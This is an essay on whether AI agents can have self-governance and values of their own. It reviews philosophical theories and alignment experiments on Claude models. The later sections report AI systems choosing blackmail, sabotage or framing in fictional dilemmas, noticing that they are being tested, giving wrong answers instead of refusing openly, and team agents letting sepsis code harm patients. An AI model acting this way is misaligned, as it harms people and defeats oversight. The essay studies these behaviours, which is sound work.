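Now suppose that researchers devise a test which self-governing agents pass 70% of the time and others pass 20% of the time. A pass gives

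*P*(*S* | pass) = (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 28%

A self-governing agent is less likely to pass this test than to complete the long task, but passing is much stronger evidence of self-governance. Evidence helps distinguish between two hypotheses when it is much more likely under one than under the other. The ratio here is 70 to 20, or 3.5, whereas for the long task it was 90 to 85, or about 1.06. Even an impressive performance can have a ratio close to 1 if an agent can easily produce it without the capacity in question.

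More hours would not help much. On these numbers, it would take about 22 successful tasks to match one pass on the test, and only if the successes were independent. They would hardly be, since whatever lets an agent without self-governance complete one repair will probably let it complete the next.

Failure is slightly more informative. If the agent fails the long task, the probability of *S* falls from 10% to about 7%, a bigger change than success brought about. Working alone can expose a missing capacity that a supervisor would have covered for. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. An owner who stepped in at every such moment might never have found this out. (The same calculation is no use if we know only that a user *let* the agent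 run, since permission is not success.)

Anandi Hattiangadi, another speaker at the symposium that Facal describes, would object to the whole calculation. Hattiangadi holds that large language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that resemblance to an agent's behaviour is not evidence of real agency. Much of this is consistent with the calculation. Models have learned from an enormous record of people planning, correcting themselves and explaining their reasons, so 85% is a plausible figure for agents without self-governance. But the behaviour would be no evidence at all only if the two percentages were exactly equal, and Hattiangadi's point about training does not show that they are.

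A good test can easily become less informative if developers train their agents on cases like those in the test. Agents without self-governance might then pass 60% of the time instead of 20%, and a pass would raise the probability of self-governance from 10% to only about 11.5%. Researchers would need to test agents in situations that training had not covered. Formosa and colleagues use a similar standard when they consider whether a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent in a limited sense. They imagine a toaster that switches on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people, and not because its designer wired the light to the heat. They would not count the toaster as a moral agent, because it can do little else, but they might count a system that weighed moral considerations across a wide range of novel cases.

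For the agent in the invoice example, the better test is still to vary its instructions and what is at stake for the customers. If it protects the records only when doing so protects someone, habit or obedience would explain that less easily than they would explain an hour of competent repairs. The developer could run this test in ten minutes while watching the screen, as long as she didn't step in before the agent decided. Passing would be direct evidence only of self-governance, and moral agency may require more.

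## Can values given by training be an agent's own?

Suppose the coding agent passes this test, so that it seems to protect the records for the customers' sake. The developer told it to repair the program that afternoon, but it already cared about customers because the company that made the model had trained it to. This doesn't by itself show that the concern belongs to the company rather than the agent, since nobody chooses what first forms them. A woman who learned honesty from her parents, for example, is no less honest for that.

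### From a brainwashed philosopher to an engineered robot

Most arguments against robot responsibility name a capacity, such as consciousness, and claim that robots lack it. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that engineers can always promise that the next model will have the missing capacity. They therefore assume, for the sake of argument, a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that this robot might still not be autonomous, because of how it came to be that way.

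They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to have its values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does and loves it. When she examines her new values, she approves of them, just as Ann approves of hers.

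The two women now have the same psychology in every respect that seems relevant. If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, as Mele thinks, the difference must lie in their histories. That counts against Frankfurt's theory, since Beth has the will she wants to have. It also limits what any behavioural test can show, because an examiner who varied Beth's circumstances would find her as devoted to philosophy as Ann in all of them.

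Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's explanation of what went wrong in Beth's case to extend the argument to robots. Mele calls values, preferences and similar motivating attitudes *pro-attitudes*. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents her from getting rid of it or greatly weakening it, even by indirect means. A pro-attitude is compelled only if it is practically unsheddable. Mele holds that an agent does not authentically possess a compelled pro-attitude unless she arranged the compulsion herself. Unlike Beth, a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust at cigarettes has done so.

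Unlike a new robot, however, Beth had earlier values for the brainwashers to erase. Mele deals with this difference by imagining a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes already in place. The agent does not yet have any control over its mental life for the devil to bypass, but Mele still counts the attitudes as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position as this agent.

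1. A robot needs some objective, such as a reward function to maximise, or it will not do anything, including learn.
2. Engineers install this objective before the robot has any control over its mental life.
3. The robot cannot shed it.
4. The objective is therefore compelled, and the robot does not possess it authentically.
5. Actions rooted in it lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, however much the robot has learned since.

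Hakli and Mäkelä worked on human groups before they turned to robots, and they think such groups always remain under their members' control. They acknowledge that robots differ, since a robot at some point becomes able to act without continuous human control. But they think this operational autonomy does not help make the robot a moral agent. Working alone, even for ten years, does not change where the robot's first objective came from. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be even partly responsible as members of a team with people.

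Hakli and Mäkelä's argument fits language models less well than the robots they had in mind. In reinforcement learning, the reward function scores a model's behaviour during training. The finished model keeps the resulting dispositions and can run without being scored. Hakli and Mäkelä could replace "reward function" with "trained dispositions", but whether a model can shed those dispositions is an empirical question. A model usually cannot alter its own weights, which supports their argument. Users sometimes talk a model out of its trained restraint, but this does not show that the model can give up its values at will.

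Another problem is that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument may rule out human autonomy too, since they say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution has given people pro-attitudes that they did not arrange to have and mostly cannot shed, such as the desire for water or a parent's love for a small child. If these undermine autonomy, nobody is autonomous, and if they do not, the robot's pro-attitudes must undermine its autonomy for some other reason.

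### Whether there was anything to override

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) assesses Hakli and Mäkelä's argument using examples from the free will literature that are closer to a robot than Beth is. In one of Mele's later examples, a nearly omniscient being named Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom in a deterministic universe. She knows that it will grow into a self-controlled man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and do what she wanted. In Derk Pereboom's example, neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, which eventually leads him to decide to kill someone. Pereboom thinks it doesn't matter whether the programming happens seconds or forty years before the decision.

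These cases divide philosophers who agree about Beth. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson see no difficulty in either kind of case, because they think responsibility depends on what an agent is like and not on what made it so. John Martin Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible if neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, because the mechanism that produces his decision is not his own. But he thinks Plum is responsible if they program him at the start, because that mechanism is the only one he has ever had. Mele has also advised compatibilists, who think that people can be free in a deterministic world, to see no significant difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's. This advice is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because their argument from the devil comes from Mele.

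In the thesis, Gudmunsen is closer to Hakli and Mäkelä than to Fischer, and tries to identify the difference between Ernie and an ordinary man that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument needs. Gudmunsen adapts an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The *causal source* of an action is, roughly, the factor with which the action varies most reliably across different circumstances. When a woman travels home because she has decided to, her decision is normally the source, since she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. The source of what Ernie does is Diana's choice. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not do something autonomously if the causal source of its action is another agent's action.

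Natural forces do not count as agents, so evolved drives do not undermine human autonomy. Parents usually do not undermine it either, because their decision to have a child does not settle how the child will act. On Gudmunsen's view, systems made by ordinary machine learning do not meet the condition, because their behaviour depends so reliably on what their designers did. An artificial agent might meet it if it evolved under conditions that gave its designers much less influence over the outcome.

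Exempting natural forces creates a problem. Mele imagines Beth turning into a copy of Ann by passing through a freak electrical field. Under Gudmunsen's condition she would still be autonomous, and Gudmunsen accepts this. But this Beth has lost the same values as in the original case, just as suddenly and with as little say. It would be odd for her to think of the new values as more truly hers on learning that a natural force had caused the change.

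By 2025 the same philosopher had concluded, more permissively, that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some theories constrain the design more than others. On Frankfurt's theory, for example, engineers would have to give the agent the right relation between its higher-order and first-order desires, but could do so by any method. On a view like Fischer's, they could give a new agent its values but not replace them later. On the causal-source view, they would have to leave the agent's conduct open enough that it did not simply follow from their own choices.

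In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares design to covert manipulation and concludes that machines are generally excused because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires they act on. Yet Courtenage concedes that a "weak" design, one that is sufficiently abstract and high-level, might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible.

If the 2025 argument succeeds, it refutes the claim that being engineered by itself rules out responsibility. It does not show that any agent now in use satisfies even the most lenient of these theories, and Hakli and Mäkelä could still be right about the robots people actually build.

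### Where training resembles an upbringing

The most common reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, which Sullins also gave to Bringsjord, is that people did not choose what shaped them either. *Artificial Persons* (2026) bases a version of this reply on John Rawls's political philosophy. Training surely predisposes a language model toward certain values, but a conception of autonomy that excluded such predispositions would be too demanding for humans as well. On this view, autonomy depends on whether a system has ends that it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds.

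Hakli and Mäkelä anticipated the comparison between training and upbringing. They answer that whether outside influence undermines autonomy depends on the kind of influence. Gudmunsen objects that this misses the point. Frankfurt and Fischer also believe that people can be autonomous in a deterministic world, yet they see nothing in design that must remove autonomy. So Hakli and Mäkelä need to say what training does that an upbringing does not.

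Training might be more precise than upbringing. Diana gets everything she wants, whereas parents get rather little of what they want, and two sisters from the same home may disagree about religion, money and politics. Developers are somewhere in between. They can measure the result, change the training and run it again, which no parent can do, but they do not write in a model's values one at a time, and training often produces behaviour that nobody wanted. But some upbringings are quite precise too. Gudmunsen thinks a person indoctrinated by a cult from birth probably lacks autonomy over many of her actions. The comparison with upbringing therefore cannot show that an agent's values are its own under every method of training, since it does not show this for every upbringing.

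Intent is a less promising difference. Developers mean to give a model certain values, but parents who teach their children to be honest mean to do that too. The philosopher Robyn Repko Waller proposes that an agent deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and brought it about. This would have the strange result that if developers trained a model to be honest and accidentally gave it a habit of flattery, the model would deserve more blame for the flattery than praise for the honesty. Gudmunsen also thinks that intent is irrelevant. If Diana foresees that implanting the zygote will change what Ernie's mother values and does twenty years later, but does not intend this, she still seems to have manipulated the mother.

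*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) locates the difference in biology. It argues that an AI system has only "acquired preferences" and no inherent values because, unlike a living thing, it does not produce its own components. At best, the paper claims, the system can form goals that serve the goal its user gives it. This last claim confuses goals with values. An agent that refuses some of its user's instructions has a standard that comes from somewhere other than those instructions. The biological difference may explain why an organism cares about staying alive, but it explains much less about why someone refuses to cheat strangers. That commitment is also acquired, and most people would sooner identify with it than with their hunger.

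The power to retrain seems to me a more serious difference than any of these.

Parents lose most of their influence as a child grows up, but a developer can return to a finished model and change its values without persuading it of anything. If the model had reflected on its original values and endorsed them, retraining would closely resemble what the dean did to Beth. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, the model was never autonomous, so they would presumably see no loss of autonomy here.

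However, the power to retrain a model does not show that its values were never its own. Beth's original values were hers even while the dean could have had her brainwashed, and on Mele's account, her autonomy was undermined only when the dean did so. Oshana might disagree, since she thinks that other people's power over someone's life can deprive that person of autonomy even if they don't use it.

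### Who keeps authority over the agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines autonomy by whether anyone retains authority over an agent, so an autonomous agent can have goals that came from training. The paper represents this authority as a *mandate*, *J*, a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. An agent is autonomous if no mandate is in force (*J* = ∅) and delegated if one is (*J* ≠ ∅).

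Owning an agent or being able to shut it down is not enough to hold a mandate. If a vendor runs an agent that acts for a customer, the customer holds the mandate. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if she sleeps the whole way. A coding agent completing a task for a developer is also delegated. The paper's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

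This criterion gives the wrong answers when used as an account of self-governance. A solicitor acts on her client's instructions and the client can dismiss her, yet she may live by principles she would not give up for any client. Conversely, if the dean retired after the brainwashing and nobody replaced him, Beth might have no one with authority over her work, but that would not make her values any more her own.

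The paper instead uses the criterion to settle who is responsible for an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts under a mandate, the person or organisation it acts for is responsible. If there is no mandate, the agent's current owner is responsible. Even an agent that is fully autonomous in this sense does not take over responsibility from people.

### A model trained on a written statement of values

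Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes how the document has changed. The 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules about which response to prefer, and drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version, whose primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, addresses Claude directly and gives an argument for each value or rule. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. An Anthropic spokesperson said that models need to understand *why* the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

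Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows it to refuse a task because of its values. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and that Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. The businesses that deploy Claude rank below Anthropic, and their users rank below them.

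Training on a set of arguments can change a model whether or not the arguments are good, and it may also shape the standards by which the model would judge them. This differs from persuasion, which the dean tried first, because someone who reads a pamphlet can remain unconvinced. Being able to give reasons for a value doesn't show that the value is one's own, since Beth could give excellent reasons for working twelve hours a day. So although giving a model reasons looks more respectful than laying down rules, Hakli and Mäkelä would have no cause to change their verdict. Gudmunsen's 2023 condition would not support a different one either, since Anthropic's choices would still be the likely causal source of what the model does.

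*Against Coercion* (2026) also criticises developers who impose a written constitution by penalising departures from it, and predicts that this strategy will fail if it relies on force or manipulation. It proposes that artificial agents could come to identify with values they share with people, such as creativity and freedom from coercion, but they would need to develop their own character by adjusting their weights as they interact with the world. Such an agent might be able to shed a value its designers gave it, which would answer part of Mele's worry, but its designers would also find it harder to predict which values it would keep.

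The reasons matter more on theories that focus on an agent's present capacities. A coding agent that has learned only never to delete files from one folder has no guidance when it finds customer records in another. If it has learned why the records matter, it may recognise that the same reason applies there. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* takes this approach to Claude. Nothing can choose the conditions that produced it, so the test is whether Claude's current values are coherent, guide its actions and survive its own reflection. A model could not pass just by saying that it endorses its values, because training could produce the statement without the endorsement. Experiments on training with the constitution give some evidence about how far the training's effects go beyond what a model says.

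Accepting correction need not count against a model on these theories. A newly qualified surgeon may let a senior colleague overrule her because she knows her own judgement is unproven. Her deference is then one of the principles she governs herself by, and she can reconsider it as she gains experience. For Kahl, who considers authorship of one's standards essential, it would matter whether Claude has any comparable part in revising its own. This would not matter on the retained-authority criterion, because Claude is a delegated agent while it works for someone who can withdraw the task, and would be one even if it had written the whole constitution itself.

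## Do AI agents act on reasons of their own?

Experiments will not settle Hakli and Mäkelä's objection, because no experiment can change where a finished agent's first values came from. But whether an agent acts on reasons is a question about how it behaves now, so researchers can test it by changing a reason and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes too. They have begun to do this with language models.

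### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of what it takes to act on reasons. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of control. A driver who steers her car to the right has *guidance control* over the turn. If she could also have steered it to the left, she has *regulative control* as well. If the steering is broken and the car would have gone right whatever she did, but she never finds out because she wants to go right, she still has guidance control but lacks regulative control. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

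Harry Frankfurt's version of the case adds someone who stands by, ready to interfere with a person's brain if she shows any sign of choosing differently, but who never has to. A developer is in a similar position if she stays at her desk during the invoice repair, ready to stop the coding agent if it tries to delete the customer records, and it never tries. If the agent had guidance control over leaving the records alone, her watching did not take that control away. (If it left them alone because she was watching, it acted on a different reason.) On Fischer's account, then, an agent's acts are no more its own when it runs unsupervised than when it has a supervisor who never needs to step in.

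An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" means the way the decision comes about, such as ordinary deliberation as opposed to hypnosis. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give exact definitions, which we can restate using sets. Let *W* be the possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to act differently. Let *R* be the scenarios in *W* where the agent recognises that reason, and *A* the scenarios in *R* where it then acts differently for that reason.

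- *Regular receptivity*: *R* has members, they form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons in them are moral.
- *Weak reactivity*: *A* has at least one member.

A man who pays $50 for a concert ticket might see that a price of $5 million would be a reason not to buy it. If he would not see $6 million as a reason too, his pattern of recognition makes no sense, and we would doubt that he responds to prices at all. Fischer and Ravizza require only a single scenario in which a person acts on such a reason to establish reactivity, because they hold that anyone who can react to one reason can react to any. Many philosophers reject this claim, and Fischer thinks the rest of the theory could survive without it.

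Todd and Tognazzini object with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but not that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His mechanism seems to meet both conditions, yet it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. One repair they consider requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason that actually applies. By that standard, an AI agent's good record with other moral reasons is not enough, because an agent that always protects medical files might still be unable to recognise what is wrong with deleting customer records.

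These conditions concern what an agent *would* do if things were different. With a person we mostly have to guess, because we can't repeat the same situation exactly. A researcher can run the same model again with one fact changed, which makes this part of the theory easier to test on machines than on people.

### Whether a machine could meet the conditions

Some philosophers think it is already clear that machines would fail Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for guidance control. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) uses guidance control to distinguish the autonomy that moral agency requires from a system's ability to operate by itself. Battaglia argues that only persons who interact and communicate with one another can meet the conditions. On this reading, responding to reasons means taking part in a practice in which people ask one another for justifications,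 give them, and accept that others are entitled to ask. A weapon that selects its own targets operates independently but does not take part in this practice.

The argument is conceptual, though it includes claims about behaviour. Battaglia writes that AI systems do not respond to challenges or modify their positions through mutual understanding or moral reflection. A coding agent can change its plan when its user points out that the records belong to real customers, so the argument has to depend on whether the change involves any understanding. Its requirements are also stricter than Fischer's. Fischer leaves open whether being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment and gratitude, being open to moral judgement, or owing people an explanation, and offers the same conditions of control for all three.

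Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, think a machine could act on reasons of its own, but that it would then have to behave ethically. They define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker and Kim regard ethical principles as conditions of coherence. Someone who lies because it is convenient has to accept that reason for everybody, but if everybody lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop being convenient. In their view, the liar's reasoning is therefore incoherent and cannot explain the lie as an action. It follows that an autonomous machine would never lie for convenience, though a machine that was merely independent of human control might.

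Hooker and Kim conclude that unethical behaviour is never autonomous action, but an embezzler's wish for money explains very well why she moved it into her own account. If they were right, it would be hard to see how anyone could deserve blame for acting unethically. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this problem because they require only that a wrongdoer *can* respond to the reasons against what she does. Hooker and Kim's requirement that a machine supply reasons for its conduct is still useful without their conclusion. They regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it, much as a bad memory might make a driver avoid a bridge without considering why.

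Language models produce reasons in great quantity, but Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that these reasons guide anything. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and a procedure then picks one, often at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, and that a model never commits itself to what it produces. A person who makes a promise sees herself as bound by it and can later admit that she broke it. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, and it has no capacity to reconcile the two. Keshet thinks models therefore fail even on accounts like Fischer's, because their behaviour is governed by statistical correlations rather than reasons.

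Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. However, a developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and this would hardly strengthen or weaken the case that the model is an agent. The contrast between correlations and reasons is also less clear than it looks. As Hooker and Kim point out, human behaviour also has a complete causal explanation, in terms of neurons, yet we do not conclude that nobody acts for a reason. Keshet also describes training only as predicting text that people wrote, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

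A functionalist would go further, holding that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a state that leads an agent to spare the records when customers would suffer, and to delete them when nobody would, might simply be its concern for customers. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. Most functionalists would agree that matching outputs is not enough, since their theory is about internal states, but they would disagree with Keshet about whether anything is still missing once the internal causal roles match too. Behavioral tests cannot settle that disagreement, but experiments can test Keshet's narrower claim that models do not respond to reasons.

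### Changing the reason and nothing else

The simplest experiment is to change only one morally relevant fact in a task and see whether the agent's conduct changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

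The questions were no harder than before, so the added statements must have made the difference. The score is hard to interpret because guessing would produce about 50%. The score alone does not show whether the model deliberately withheld half of the answers or just became worse at finding them. Giving a wrong answer is also a strange response to a bad purpose when the model could have refused openly.

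A model might react to alarming words without detecting the purpose behind them. A stricter experiment would use the same words for a harmless purpose and a harmful one. One user could ask which plants poison dogs because she wants to keep them out of her garden, and another because she wants to grow them where a neighbour's dog plays. The experiment would also remove reasons, not only add them. If the developer tells the coding agent that the customer records are invented test data, the main reason for leaving them alone is gone. An agent that still refuses to touch the folder may be following a habit.

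Conduct should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but Claude Sonnet 4's did not. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put the model in a fictional situation where it could sabotage cancer research. It behaved much worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name made no difference to the stakes for patients, so this pattern is about as hard to understand as the concert-goer's.

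Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model partly detaches from the character its safety training gave it and falls back on what it learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. This makes Fischer and Ravizza's account hard to apply, because it tests one kind of mechanism at a time. The model's weights are the same under both names, but one could argue that each character is a separate mechanism. Fischer relies on intuition to tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and few people have firm intuitions about a case like this.

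### Whether the stated reason does the work

An agent can do the right thing and give an excellent reason for it that isn't why it acted. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with a long list of rules, each permitting the siren for a non-emergency trip between two particular places at a particular hour. Each rule looks harmless on its own, since other drivers would hardly notice if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for all the rules is to save time, and if ambulances always used their sirens to save time, drivers would stop giving way. Someone who assessed only the stated rules would wrongly approve of the ambulance.

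Testing whether a stated reason causes an act requires changing the reason while keeping the situation the same. A researcher could edit the reasoning a model writes before it acts and see whether it then does something else. Kutasov and colleagues changed the reasons during training instead. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also discussed its values and why it was refusing reduced the rate to about 3%.

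Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the explanations seem to have mattered, but it is less clear what the model learned from them. To produce the better examples, the researchers had instructed a model to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from greater deference rather than a better grasp of why blackmail is wrong. The improvement also does not show that the model considers the explanations whenever it acts. A child who has learned why stealing is wrong may steal less without thinking of the explanation each time she passes a shop.

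Some of the reasoning in these experiments closely fits Fischer and Ravizza's distinction. One model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then put its goal first and chose blackmail anyway. If we take the text at face value, the model recognised the moral reason but failed to react to it, as people often do.

It is becoming harder to judge whether to take such text at face value. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This does not show that the reasons it does write are false. A driver who brakes for a child acts for a reason even if she doesn't put it into words. But researchers can learn less from what the model writes, so they need ways to look inside the model.

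Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such method, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their evaluations, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps a model used in its reasoning. With a tool like this, a researcher could check whether the coding agent was representing anything about customers when it decided to spare the records. Finding such a concept would not prove that it caused the decision, so she would still have to suppress it and see whether the agent then deleted the folder.

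For some purposes, what caused a model's decision may not matter. *Black Box Deployed* proposes that when a model serves in a morally sensitive role, people should judge its explanations by whether they are intelligible and well grounded, even if the model constructed them after the decision. That may be a sensible standard for a customer-service system, but meeting it doesn't show whether the system acted on a reason. Good explanations can even mislead us about this. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in the clouds. They point out that the impression is not always wrong, and recommend assessing each capacity separately.

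### Whether values carry over to new situations

A model that has learned a reason, and not just a list of forbidden acts, should behave better in situations unlike those it trained on. Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model never had to act in these conversations, but it afterwards behaved much better in the fictional dilemmas where it had to act. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

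Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. In the full procedure, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

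Training on close copies of the test was much less reliable. It lowered the scores on the dilemmas themselves but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In December 2026, Lindsey thought that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence suggests that models can learn values that carry over to new situations, but that developers cannot yet count on it.

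A model may also realise that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the insides of models, recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it had recognised them as evaluations. That score is weak evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. In ordinary unsupervised work, an agent has less reason to suspect that anyone arranged the situation. This gives some support to the idea that operational autonomy can provide evidence, although the agent's belief that the situation is real is what matters, and it could hold that belief while a supervisor was watching.

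### When other agents share the task

People often behave worse in groups than alone, and so do AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In this task, patients died if the program missed their sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

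Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So how well a model keeps to its values in a team on one task is a poor predictor of how well it will on another.

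The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the single agent's advantage remained once they took these behaviours into account:

| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's remaining advantage |
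|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing the whole program | 18.4 points |
| Testing and finding harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, finding harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

An agent that never tests the program cannot recognise that patients will die, while one that finds the harm and leaves it alone has recognised the reason without reacting to it. Most of the advantage disappears only in the last row, which suggests that failures to react mattered more than failures to recognise. This reading is rough because trying to fix a program is closely tied to how well it ends up working, and because the order in which the researchers added the behaviours could affect the figures. The explanation also fits the sepsis task much better than the news task.

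The agents may still have had values of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues cite 1960s research on bystanders in emergencies, and nobody doubts that those bystanders were moral agents. A coder who stays within the assigned module may also be acting sensibly, since agents that freely rewrite other people's work cause problems too. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably work. The model was the same throughout, so it evidently could protect the patients, but whether it did depended heavily on whose job it was. The experiments covered only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

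### Examining and revising a value

On theories like Christman's, a self-governing person must not only act steadily but also be able to reflect on her commitments and keep or change them. A researcher could test for this by giving a model good and bad arguments against one of its values, all worded with equal confidence and about the same length. The model fails if it gives way to all of them, because it is merely compliant, or to none, because it is not really examining the value. If it revises the value in response to a good argument, its later conduct should change to match, including in cases the argument did not mention.

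Existing results mostly concern an earlier question, whether a model has a consistent view of its values. After training on documents about the constitution, the models that recalled it best tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values and to resort to blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues infer that these models had not just memorised the text. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Under Frankfurt's theory, the question is whether an agent wants the motives that move it. A model that describes one set of values as Claude's and a somewhat different set as its own has not given a clear answer.

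Reflection also requires some access to one's own internal states. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, mentions evidence that models can report on them. It treats a tool based on this ability as a source of hypotheses that researchers should check by other means. A model's claim to have examined its values would need the same checking.

Even a successful revision might not last, because a coding agent with fixed weights that is convinced by an argument will begin its next session unconvinced unless it kept a note. Two sessions of the same model could also accept opposite revisions on the same afternoon. This is a more serious form of Keshet's complaint about promises, because the two sessions may never notice that they disagree. Memory could help a single agent keep to its revisions, but it would not reconcile that agent with every other copy of the model. Whether the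 copies need to agree depends on whether we think of the agent as the model or as a single session, and theories of autonomy developed for people have had little need to decide this.

### Whose reasons they are

Suppose a coding agent passes all four tests. It leaves the customer records alone only when someone would otherwise suffer, the reason it gives is the one it acted on, it behaves the same way in a team, and it revises its values sensibly. Fischer would still ask whether the mechanism that produces its actions is the agent's own, a condition Plum fails when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult.

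For Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which means seeing themselves as agents whose choices affect the world. They must actually believe this about themselves, so a language model would not meet the condition just by writing "I deleted the file, and that was my mistake". Better tools for reading a model's internal states might reveal a state that works like this belief, which would satisfy a functionalist. Keshet would ask whether that state meant anything to the model, and Battaglia would ask whether the model recognised the person it was apologising to.

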